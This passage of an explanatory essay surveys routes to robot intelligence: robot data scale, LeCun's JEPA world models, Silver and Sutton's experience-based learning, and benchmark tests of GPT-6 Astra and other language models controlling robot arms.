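Generalist explained in April 2026 that the pretraining data for GEN-0 and GEN-1 came from people wearing or holding cheap recording devices. People often describe these hours of recordings as robot data, and the company's first announcement gave that impression. If the comparison included only recordings of robots, the gap would be even larger.

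At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported in 2025, collecting 90,000 years of data would take about 1,500 years. About 400,000 people recording full time could do it in one year, and at $10 an hour, their wages would come to about $8 billion. That is a lot of money for a robotics start-up, but it might not be for the largest technology companies if they were confident that the data would work.

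Hours are a poor unit for this comparison, though, because a model doesn't read at human speed. A person reads about 19,000 tokens an hour. Each command to the largest robot in π0's training data has 18 numbers, so at 50 commands a second, an hour of data contains 3.2 million numbers, excluding images. If all of GEN-1's data were in this format, it would contain about 1.6 trillion numbers, and Llama 3's training text would be only nine times larger.

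Counting numbers has the opposite fault, because it counts repetition as new data. An arm that stays still for a minute produces 3,000 nearly identical commands, and a robot that folds the same box all day adds little after the first hour. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. A better measure would be how much another hour of data, or another thousand dollars' worth, improves a robot on tasks it hasn't practised. That improvement depends on what the model has already learned, so no single figure for the gap can show whether robotics has enough data.

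### Where more data could come from

The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot. The recording contains exactly the commands this robot needs. But every hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time and an hour on a robot. Generalist says that operators often can't feel what the robot touches and must cope with delays, so they move slowly and the model learns slow movements.

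Recording people directly is cheaper. NVIDIA used 100,000 hours of first-person video to help train GR00T 2, a model that predicts what will happen next together with the robot's actions. *Practice Makes Precise*, an article on the company's blog (Docca, 2026), reports that the model averaged 71% on 50 tasks after one demonstration of each and 95% after five. Human video doesn't record force, however, and it shows hands doing things that a two-fingered gripper can't. Generalist partly avoids this mismatch by having people work with special handheld grippers, but this means it can't use the enormous amount of video that already exists.

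Simulation could supply almost unlimited practice, and has worked well for walking. Handling objects is harder to simulate. If the simulated friction or stiffness is slightly wrong, a grip that holds a cup in simulation may drop it in reality, and training may reward movements that succeed only because of the simulator's errors. Docca describes new software that simulates cables, cloth and a strawberry squashed by a gripper, so these errors may be shrinking. GEN-1.5 was pretrained without simulated data, which shows that a company can make considerable progress without it.

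Robots in commercial use could also record their work, as cars do for companies that develop self-driving software. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a cloud service that lets other companies adapt its models to their own robots. Because π0.7 can learn from failures, data from working robots is more useful than it once was. But a company can't deploy a large fleet until its robots are good enough for customers to want them, and the first paying jobs will probably be repetitive ones in factories and warehouses. A fleet could therefore collect millions of hours of data with little variety.

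### The language models inside the robots

Physical Intelligence follows the embodied route with its own staff, data and tests, but part of its trained model comes from the language route. π0 started from PaliGemma and π0.7 from Gemma 3, both Google models trained on text and images. The network that generates π0.7's target pictures was also trained on web data first. The company therefore competes with Google's robotics group while using Google's models, and it benefits when Google releases a better one. Its investors include OpenAI and CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company.

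Generalist is the main exception. In an essay on its approach, it says it trained about 99% of GEN-1's weights from scratch, and calls vision-language training a "crutch" for companies that don't have enough physical data. GEN-1's results show that a model can learn simple jobs very well without a large language-trained backbone, but not that starting from scratch is better. To test that, Generalist would need to train two models on the same half a million hours of data, one starting from random weights and one from a vision-language model, and compare them on unfamiliar objects and instructions as well as on folding boxes.

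Generalist also claims, much more broadly, that machines can make sense of "all the knowledge on Wikipedia" only through experience of the physical world. Success at packing phones is not evidence for this claim, which is close to the old argument that intelligence needs a body.

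## LeCun and Silver leave large laboratories to pursue other routes

Around the end of 2025, Yann LeCun and David Silver left large laboratories to start companies. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. Silver had led the DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both think that pretraining on text is the wrong foundation for intelligence. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching and advises other researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, but Silver wants to build a system that learns almost everything by reinforcement learning.

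### LeCun's plan and his case against tokens

LeCun published his plan, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", in 2022. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, people and animals seem to learn an enormous amount about how the world works by observing it. LeCun wanted machines to do the same. One part of his proposed system would estimate the current state of the world from sensors. A world model would predict where each possible series of actions would lead, and another part would score the predicted outcomes. The system would then search for the actions with the best score.

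It would search at several levels. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) gives the example of travelling from an office in New York to Paris. The top level plans only to get to the airport and catch a flight. The level below takes getting to the airport as its goal and plans to go down to the street and find a taxi.

Language models output one token at a time, and LeCun (2025) argued that this dooms them, because the chance of a correct answer shrinks with its length:

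P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here e is the chance that any one token makes the answer wrong, and n is the number of tokens. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Current models often correct their mistakes, which helps them write long proofs. The argument would also apply to LeCun's plan, since a world model that predicts many steps ahead bases each prediction on the one before.

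In 2024 LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were bad at. In April 2026 he asked in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) why AI could win a mathematics olympiad but not clear the dinner table. His case now depends mainly on the physical world, where it is much stronger.

### Why not predict every pixel?

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Early video predictors therefore produced a single best guess, which was blurred because it averaged the possibilities. Modern video generators start from random noise, as π0 does, so blur is no longer a good objection to them.

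The remaining objection is that predicting pixels is wasteful. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained this way has to predict the position of each blade of grass and each leaf on a tree. Nobody can foresee these details, and a robot seldom needs them, but the model is still penalised for getting them wrong.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns the video into lists of numbers, known as a representation, and a second network predicts the representation of the missing or future part. The two networks learn together, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as those of the grass. This makes prediction easier even when the representation contains more numbers than the image. In V-JEPA 2's robot experiments, a frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains about 197,000 numbers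 and its representation about 360,000.

LeCun goes further and says that generative prediction, which tries to reproduce the data itself, does not work for images, video or sensor readings. That claim is too strong, because Veo 3 learned a lot of everyday physics this way. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, argues more cautiously that realistic-looking video doesn't show whether a model has captured physical laws well enough for planning.

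### The loss and the danger of collapse

To train V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues hid patches of a video and had the model predict the representations of those patches. The penalty is

‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

x is the video with patches hidden, y is the whole video, and m gives the positions of the hidden patches. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder that supplies the correct answers. The bars mean adding up the absolute differences. If the target for a patch were (0.9, −0.2) and the prediction (0.7, 0.1), the penalty would be 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

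The encoder can easily reduce the penalty to zero by outputting the same numbers for every video. The predictor is then always right, but the representation is useless. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't reduce its penalty this way, because the pixels are fixed in advance.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse through the way it updates Ē. After each training step, the copy's weights become an average of their old values and the encoder's new ones, weighted almost entirely toward the old values. Training also holds the copy's output fixed as the target, so it can lower the penalty only by improving the prediction. The formula still allows a constant output, which would score zero. In practice training doesn't produce one, and LeCun admitted in 2024 that researchers did not completely understand why.

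Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a more direct method in *LeJEPA* (2025), which drops the slow copy and adds a second term to the loss:

L = (1 − λ) L_sim + λ L_SIGReg

The first term rewards the encoder for giving similar representations to two altered views of the same image. The second penalises the encoder if the spread of many images' representations along randomly chosen directions differs from a bell curve. Giving every image the same output produces no spread, so the penalty is large. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. *SEEC* (2026), a study of photographs of the outside of the eye, used a λ of 0.05 and 256 directions.

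Balestriero and LeCun argued that when nobody knows what later tasks will require, the best shape for a representation is a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) disputes this, and found that the second term fails to produce that shape in practice, partly because the first term works against it. Das and Chaudhari's looser version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image test with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The training method for JEPAs is evidently less settled than the one for language models, where next-token prediction has hardly changed since GPT-3.

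### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained a billion-weight encoder on a million still images and 22 million videos totaling more than a million hours. None of this data included robot commands. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The predictor also took in the arm's movements, so it learned how a scene changes after a given movement.

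The arm works from a picture of the goal. The software tries 800 possible movements in the model and keeps those whose predicted representations are closest to that of the goal picture. It then tries new movements similar to these and repeats the process ten times. The arm makes the resulting movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the software plans again.

The researchers tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier robot policy that learns by imitation, which they had trained further on the same collection of recordings. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory:

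| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as Octo on every task, so training on video can greatly reduce the robot data needed for simple tasks. But Octo was a weak baseline by June 2025, when π0 had already folded laundry. The numbers are also noisy. V-JEPA 2 succeeded far more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test, even though picking it up requires grasping it.

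For picking and placing, the researchers had to give the model pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the goal, because it could not plan that far ahead. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The model took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while π0 could issue 800 commands in that time.

A second comparison bears more directly on LeCun's argument. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video generator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, to plan movements for the same arm. Cosmos needed four minutes per movement, even with only a tenth as many options to evaluate in each round, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. Generating video was clearly a slow way to plan on that hardware. But no one had previously reported using Cosmos to control a robot, and a system designed for the purpose might have done much better.

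In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) trained the successor model to represent both visible and hidden patches accurately, and raised its success at grasping, the earlier model's weakest skill, by 20 percentage points. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), earlier models had failed because they could not judge depth well enough.

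### Has a four-year-old seen more data than a language model?

LeCun often supports his case with a calculation. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. In the version from April 2026, LeCun assumes that two million nerve fibres lead from the eyes to the brain and that each carries about one byte a second:

58 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 bytes

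A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, has received about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, slightly less than the child has seen.

Two years earlier, LeCun had assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and a language model with a smaller training set, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data. The lower rate is easier to defend. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a human eye sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, or a little over one byte per fibre. At that rate, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would come to about the same number of bytes as the child takes in over four years.

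A byte count also includes repeated information. Streaming services shrink high-definition video about 300-fold with little visible loss, because most of each frame resembles the one before. The eye already removes some of this repetition, since it has over 100 million light-sensitive cells and only about a million fibres leading out, so the signal in the optic nerve can't be as repetitive as raw video. That signal could still be very repetitive, because small children spend much of their time looking at the same few rooms.

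Text can also be compressed, and we can estimate by how much. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that the best possible language model would have a loss of around 1.7 nats per token, or about 2.5 bits. Thirty trillion tokens would then contain about 9 × 10^12 bytes of unpredictable information. The child's data would contain more than this only if it could be compressed by a factor of less than about 12. That seems unlikely for four years of family life, though the 1.7 was a rough guess and nobody has measured how much the child's data can be compressed.

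LeCun has answered this kind of objection by arguing that repetition is useful. A child who walks around a chair gets thousands of nearly identical views, and learns from their similarity that the chair is one solid object. This is a reasonable account of how the learning works, but it also means that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

Children born blind receive none of these 10^14 bytes, and they still learn to talk, reason and find their way around. They can touch and hear, so the calculation might still support an argument for the senses in general, but it can't show that intelligence depends on a large volume of visual data. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, though at lower resolution. Yet it needs a photograph of each step to put a cup on a table, which a four-year-old can do without one.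 Children may have a better learning method, or may benefit from choosing what to do and look at.

### Meta's reorganisation and AMI Labs

In June 2025, the same month FAIR released V-JEPA 2, Meta reorganised its AI work around language models. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" while the company favoured teams with products to deliver.

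LeCun left in November. In an interview reprinted in Celebs Over 50's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, he recalled telling Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better" elsewhere and share the cost with other companies. He also said that Zuckerberg had always supported the research. LeCun has reason to be polite about Meta, a possible customer of his new company, but there is some evidence for his claim. V-JEPA 2.1 came out four months after he left, so Meta had not simply shut the work down.

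LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health-technology company Nabla, is chief executive.

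LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that AMI's models were for "any situation where you need an intelligent system to run something physical". He gives the example of a jet engine with more than 1,000 sensors, whose behaviour a world model could learn to predict. Household robots are not AMI's main aim. LeCun also says that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" makes no sense, because human intelligence is highly specialised. AMI therefore differs from the language laboratories in its stated goal as well as in its data and training objective. The main thing it shares with them is the architecture, since V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer.

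AMI has released little that outsiders can test. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* lists theoretical papers and a partnership with Nabla, but no public model by August 2026. LeCun told the BBC in July that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

LeCun and LeBrun describe the company's relation to language models differently. At a lecture covered by Brown University (2026), LeCun said it was "complete BS" to expect language models to reach human-level intelligence. LeBrun told TechCrunch that world models complement language models rather than replace them. There is already evidence for LeBrun's view. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with eight billion weights, and the combination got the best results for its size on several video question-answering tests. A laboratory that builds language models could use a successful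 JEPA in the same way without giving up its existing work.

LeCun said in the same lecture that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into language models. AMI's billion dollars is less than 1% of that, so if its models are worse than language models, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the idea or the smaller budget.

### World models for places and for robots

Other companies say they build world models, but they often mean something LeCun rejects. He says a world model should only predict the results of actions in an abstract form, and should not be a simulator or a video generator. World Labs, founded by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sells Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes that a person can explore. TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup* mentions reports that World Labs was in talks to raise money at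 a valuation of $5 billion. A scene with no visible detail would be useless to a game designer, so AMI Labs and World Labs may both be right about what their customers need.

In robotics, the two ideas compete more directly. A world action model, or WAM, is a robot policy that predicts what the camera will show next together with the movements that will bring it about. NVIDIA researchers introduced a well-known example, DreamZero, in February 2026. They built it by further training a video generator with 14 billion weights on robot recordings. Most VLAs start from a model of pictures and text, which can recognize a shoelace but may never have learned how one moves, while a video generator has learned something about that movement.

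NVIDIA's researchers reported that DreamZero did more than twice as well as leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places. It also ran fast enough to update its plan seven times a second, whereas Cosmos needed four minutes. This speed weakens the claim that predicting pixels is too wasteful for controlling robots. The method may still waste computation, but a company with enough chips can apparently use it anyway.

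JEPA researchers have since built their own WAM. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) is a single model trained to predict the next representation and to produce movements by flow matching, the method used in π0. It produces several possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and chooses among them. LeWAM succeeded on 90% of tasks that involve contact with objects, compared with 29% for earlier JEPAs. On longer tasks the success rate rose from 11% to 46%, and planning was 32 times faster.

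LeWAM is much better than earlier JEPAs, but these figures don't compare it with DreamZero. Its success rate on longer tasks is still under half. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a related model, lists short planning horizons as a limitation and suggests planning at several levels as a remedy. That kind of planning, which LeCun illustrates with a taxi ride to the airport, is still mostly a proposal.

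### Silver, Sutton and the "Era of Experience"

Silver objects to the language route because of where its data comes from. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that systems trained on human data would struggle to go beyond what people already know, and that the best source of new data was a system's own attempts to do things. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* describes their history of the field, in which AlphaGo belongs to an era of simulation, GPT-3 opens an era of human data, and AlphaProof opens the era of experience in 2024.

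AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics, shows that experience need not be physical. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by trying steps and checking them with a proof program. Silver and Sutton use "experience" to mean only acting, observing the result and receiving a reward that does not depend on anyone's opinion, and AlphaProof did all of this without a camera or arm.

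Silver and Sutton want future systems to keep learning for months or years, with rewards based on measured results. A fitness assistant's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. But somebody has to decide how to combine these, and an assistant rewarded only for steps could exhaust its user. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human feedback could adjust the reward over time. The blogger barisdeniz, in *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that they don't explain how such a system would choose between conflicting signals. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because the rules determine who has won.

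Sutton made a more basic objection to language models on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025. He said the models learn what a person would say, not what will happen if the models act. He regards a goal as essential to intelligence, and he argued that predicting the next token is not a goal about the world because the prediction changes nothing outside the model. Without such a goal, he said, there is no right thing to say, so the model cannot learn from saying the wrong thing.

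Patel answered in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for producing the token that comes next in the text and 0 for any other. If it gives that token a probability of p, its average reward is p. Reinforcement learning raises p and next-token prediction raises log p, so both change the weights in the same direction, but by different amounts.

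But this doesn't meet Sutton's point about consequences. In pretraining, the next sentence of the book is the same whatever the model predicted.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, applies this argument in full. Company records cited by Fortune (2026) show that the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set it up in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January, after leaving DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation in the largest seed round in European history, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). Silver has promised to give away everything he makes from his shares.

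The company wants to build what it calls a superlearner, which would learn everything, from basic motor skills to scientific discoveries, through its own experience. Two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, describe part of the method as "No pre-training" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

Silver has a good precedent for learning without human data. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned from human games. In 2017 his team introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat the older program by 100 games to none. Human games were unnecessary for training and may have been a handicap.

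In self-play, one copy of the program beats the other however badly both play, so the program can learn from every game. Few other tasks have this advantage. A network that starts from nothing and tries to prove a theorem will almost never succeed, and without rewards it has nothing to learn from. If it chooses at random among 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is one in 10^50. Ineffable will therefore need a long series of easier tasks, each within reach of a system that has mastered the previous one.

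LeCun advises abandoning reinforcement learning because of the same difficulty. He thinks a system should learn a world model first and use rewards only to correct that model when a plan fails. Silver could answer that passive video shows what other people chose to do, and that to discover anything new, a system has to try things nobody has filmed.

### Have language models absorbed the idea?

An obvious objection to Silver and Sutton is that language models already learn from experience. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a pretrained language model that it had trained further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek gave it no human examples of how to reason, but the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. Silver and Sutton cited this work themselves. Laboratories now use similar training to teach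 models to write software and use websites.

Laboratories would not have spent so much on rewards if imitation had been enough, so they have conceded part of Sutton's objection. This was a small concession for OpenAI, which had already suggested adding reinforcement learning in its 2020 GPT-3 paper.

R1-Zero is better evidence for starting with human data than for doing without it. The model could learn from rewards because pretraining on human text had already made it good enough to solve some of the problems. Patel compares human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still worth burning to get an industrial civilisation started. Ineffable would have to show that a system can get started without human data, in a field less clearly defined than Go, and at an affordable cost.

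Language models also lack the continual learning that Sutton calls for. A released model's weights are usually fixed, so whatever it works out for one user is lost unless software saves it as notes. Further training can overwrite earlier knowledge. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on the problem with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far too complex for any model or simulator to capture in advance, so a system has to keep correcting itself. Sutton now credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence.

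Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton wants. If Patel is right, a laboratory that mainly wants to reach AGI before its rivals should stay with language models for now, even if it agrees with Sutton about how an intelligent system should learn.

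## GPT-6 Astra controls robots without a robot-specific policy

If language models reach AGI first, as Patel expects, they will eventually have to handle physical objects. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within weeks several research groups found that it could control a robot arm by choosing each movement itself. Laboratories had usually used policies trained on robot data for this. The groups' experiments are the most direct test so far of whether the language-model path extends to physical tasks.

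Researchers had good reasons to expect this approach to fail. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists three objections they had raised: language models respond too slowly, have a poor sense of space, and understand too little about physical causes. Isola thinks these limits are starting to disappear. The tests of Astra support that view fairly well for the sense of space, but much less for speed.

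### Anthropic's earlier tests

In Project Fetch, an experiment in August 2025, Anthropic gave two teams of people a four-legged robot and a series of tasks that ended with fetching a beach ball. The teams had to connect their computers to the robot, read its sensors and write software to move it. Only one team could use Claude. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed.

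Less than a year later, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 work without human help. It was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed, but it still had trouble moving the ball precisely. Project Fetch was mostly a test of programming, because none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as working out how to drive the robot's motors.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several language models on a robot arm, a real four-legged robot and simulated bodies, varying how much control the model had. On LIBERO-40, a set of simulated arm tasks, newer models got further through each task, but none completed more than 5.5% of the tasks. Two months before Astra, language models could nearly always write code for a robot, but they rarely completed a task when they controlled the robot's movements directly.

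### How Astra moves an arm

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran the first large test of Astra. They used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms, which some of them had helped to build. Their harness repeats four steps:

1. Astra receives pictures from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, along with the positions of both grippers and a written description of the task.
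2. It replies with a target for one or both grippers, giving a position in metres, an angle, and an opening between 0 (closed) and 1 (open).
3. Fixed software checks whether the arm can reach the target, calculates the joint angles and moves the arm there.
4. Astra receives new pictures and a note of how far the gripper ended up from the target.

The cycle can repeat up to 100 times, or until the arm has used up the benchmark's movement allowance. Astra gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the pictures. It also has no ready-made commands such as "pick up the cup".

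In this harness, unlike in SayCan, the software between the language model and the motors only does geometry and has no learned components. Astra still doesn't control the motors directly. It chooses where the hand should go, and the software works out how to move the joints.

### Had Astra already trained on robot data?

Zhang and colleagues did not train Astra on robot data, but OpenAI may have done so earlier. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI did not tick the box for other kinds of data, where it would presumably have listed robot movements as a separate category.

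Robot data could still have got into the training data, because recordings of a robot are easy to store as video with numbers written as text. OpenAI also says in its summary that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on "a wide variety of tasks", and that it generates synthetic data where examples are scarce. It doesn't mention robots in either place, but it doesn't rule them out. Videos of robots are also common on the web. The safest description is that Astra controls robots without a robot-specific policy and without training by the testers, which doesn't mean it never learned from robots.

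### Astra against 40 specialised policies

Zhang and colleagues ran each RoboDojo task 50 times, for 2,100 trials, and compared Astra with the published results of 40 specialised policies. Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time. The best specialised policy, DM0.5 from the company Dexmal, managed 19.34%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 managed 6.91%. These averages give equal weight to five groups of tasks, and the groups look very different:

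| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (including rearranged scenes) | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% |

Astra does best when the hard part is working out what to do. It solved an equation with physical objects in 40% of attempts, a task no specialised policy ever completed. It built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised policy, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

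Specialised policies usually depend on demonstrations of the task, and the benchmark supplies none for the open-ended group. Without that group, DM0.5 would lead Astra 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received a written description of each task and how it is scored, which the specialised policies did not. So I would not read much into Astra's overall lead of three points. I find it more surprising that a general model came anywhere near the specialised policies.

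With the same harness, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of trials, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.92% of a smaller number of trials. A large part of Astra's score must therefore come from the model itself.

Astra could also adjust to some strange conditions. Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every coordinate in eight pickup scenes that it could solve, without explaining the change. It still succeeded in four. In one of them, it noted from a wrist camera that it had forward and back reversed, then lifted the scissors. The allowed range of coordinates in its instructions had also changed, which may have given it a clue. Turning the pictures upside down did not affect its success, but randomly shifting each movement by about 10 cm reduced it to three of the eight scenes.

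### How much the harness matters

Astra's 4% on precision tasks looks like a basic weakness, but part of it came from the harness. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, started with the harness that Zhang and colleagues had used and changed it a little at a time. They measured the RoboDojo score, which includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, on a smaller set of 111 trials:

| Change, added to those above it | Score |
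|---|---|
| Original harness | 29.7 |
| Keep every picture from the attempt | 34.7 |
| Stop each movement after 0.8 seconds and look again | 38.0 |
| Report what the gripper's sensors measure | 39.8 |
| Add depth estimated from the pictures | 42.4 |
| Let Astra run code, and remove the limit of 100 decisions | 50.3 |

The second change helped because the planning software occasionally sent the arm on a wild detour, and Astra could not respond until the movement ended. After Wang and colleagues cut these movements short, the precision score rose from 9.4 to 25.0, about the same as DM0.5's. It then fell to 19.7 when they added the sensor readings. They ran each version only once, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

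Nearly all the code Astra ran was geometry. To pick up a test tube, for instance, it took the tube's position in the picture and the known position of the camera, and calculated where the line of sight met the table. Its next command was within 1.2 mm of that position. It used this method to place all three tubes in a rack, in a scene where it had previously failed.

Several more elaborate kinds of help did not clearly improve the score: named skills, marked grasping points and a library of routines that an agent wrote for itself. Wang and colleagues found that Astra did worse when it had to give targets relative to the gripper's current position, and they report that Nvidia's Astranomy study found the same.

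Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, did get a large gain from ready-made routines. They had one language model write tools that each carry out a complete action, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Another model then chose a tool, looked at the result and chose again. Across five RoboDojo tasks and four models, success rose from 18% with direct control to 53%:

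| Model | Direct control | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 60% |

Much of the gain came from a single task, swapping blocks, for which one tool already contained part of the solution. Without that task, the average still rises from 22.5% to 42.5%. Each figure in the table comes from 25 trials, which is too few to rank the models. But the tools narrowed the gap between the best and worst model from 24 points to 12, which suggests that a good harness can make up for some of a weaker model's shortcomings.

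### RoboLab and a small model that lacked only movement

RoboLab, another benchmark of simulated robot tasks, has no training demonstrations, so neither Astra nor a specialised policy can practise on it. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a team that included the AI group SenseNova found that Astra beat the specialised policies they compared it with but had only moderate success.

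*Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra scored 72.2% on 120 RoboLab tasks adapted for a two-armed robot. The harness found each object in the camera images and measured its 3D position, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' tests Astra had to estimate object positions visually. A RoboLab score therefore means little unless we know the robot and the harness, and none of these scores can be compared with RoboDojo scores.

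Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, completed only 8.3% of the RoboLab tasks in the same harness. Pikus and colleagues at Luma AI found that its written plan named the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. Many of the incorrect commands specified positions the arm could not reach, and others stopped the gripper above the object.

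They then trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on 40 simple tasks in simulation, such as stacking and picking things up. It learned from its own successful attempts, without recordings of real robots or help from a stronger model. Its plans hardly changed, but afterwards 85% of its commands were correct and it completed 74% of the RoboLab tasks, about the same as Astra.

On ten real tasks, with three attempts at each, the trained Qwen and Astra each succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. Qwen took 146 seconds and cost $0.29 per task, while Astra took 397 seconds and cost $4.87. In a different harness, from the company Robocurve, Astra succeeded in only 37% of attempts at the same tasks.

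Pretraining on text and images, then, was enough for Qwen to interpret the task but not to carry it out. It gained the missing ability fairly easily through practice with a simulated body. This is encouraging for companies that want to build robots on language models, but it suggests that language alone may not be enough.

### Demonstrations and ten times the steps

The highest RoboDojo result, 81.9%, comes from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* In that paper, Astra was given two advantages it lacked in the first tests.

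Before the test, Astra studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and put together a package of notes, example movements, pictures and code. It could consult the package during each attempt, but its weights did not change. In one comparison on RoboDojo, the package raised Astra's success rate from 15.6% to 29.7%.

The team also let Astra take up to ten times as many steps as the benchmark normally allows. This roughly tripled its success, because it could detect a failed grasp and try again. It completed about three quarters of the attempts it had not finished within the normal limit.

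Both advantages are legitimate, but they change what the result means. The demonstrations are robot data, which Astra used as context and a specialised policy would have used for training. So the 81.9% doesn't measure what a model learns about movement from text and images alone. The specialised policies' published results used the normal number of steps, and some of those policies might have improved with more.

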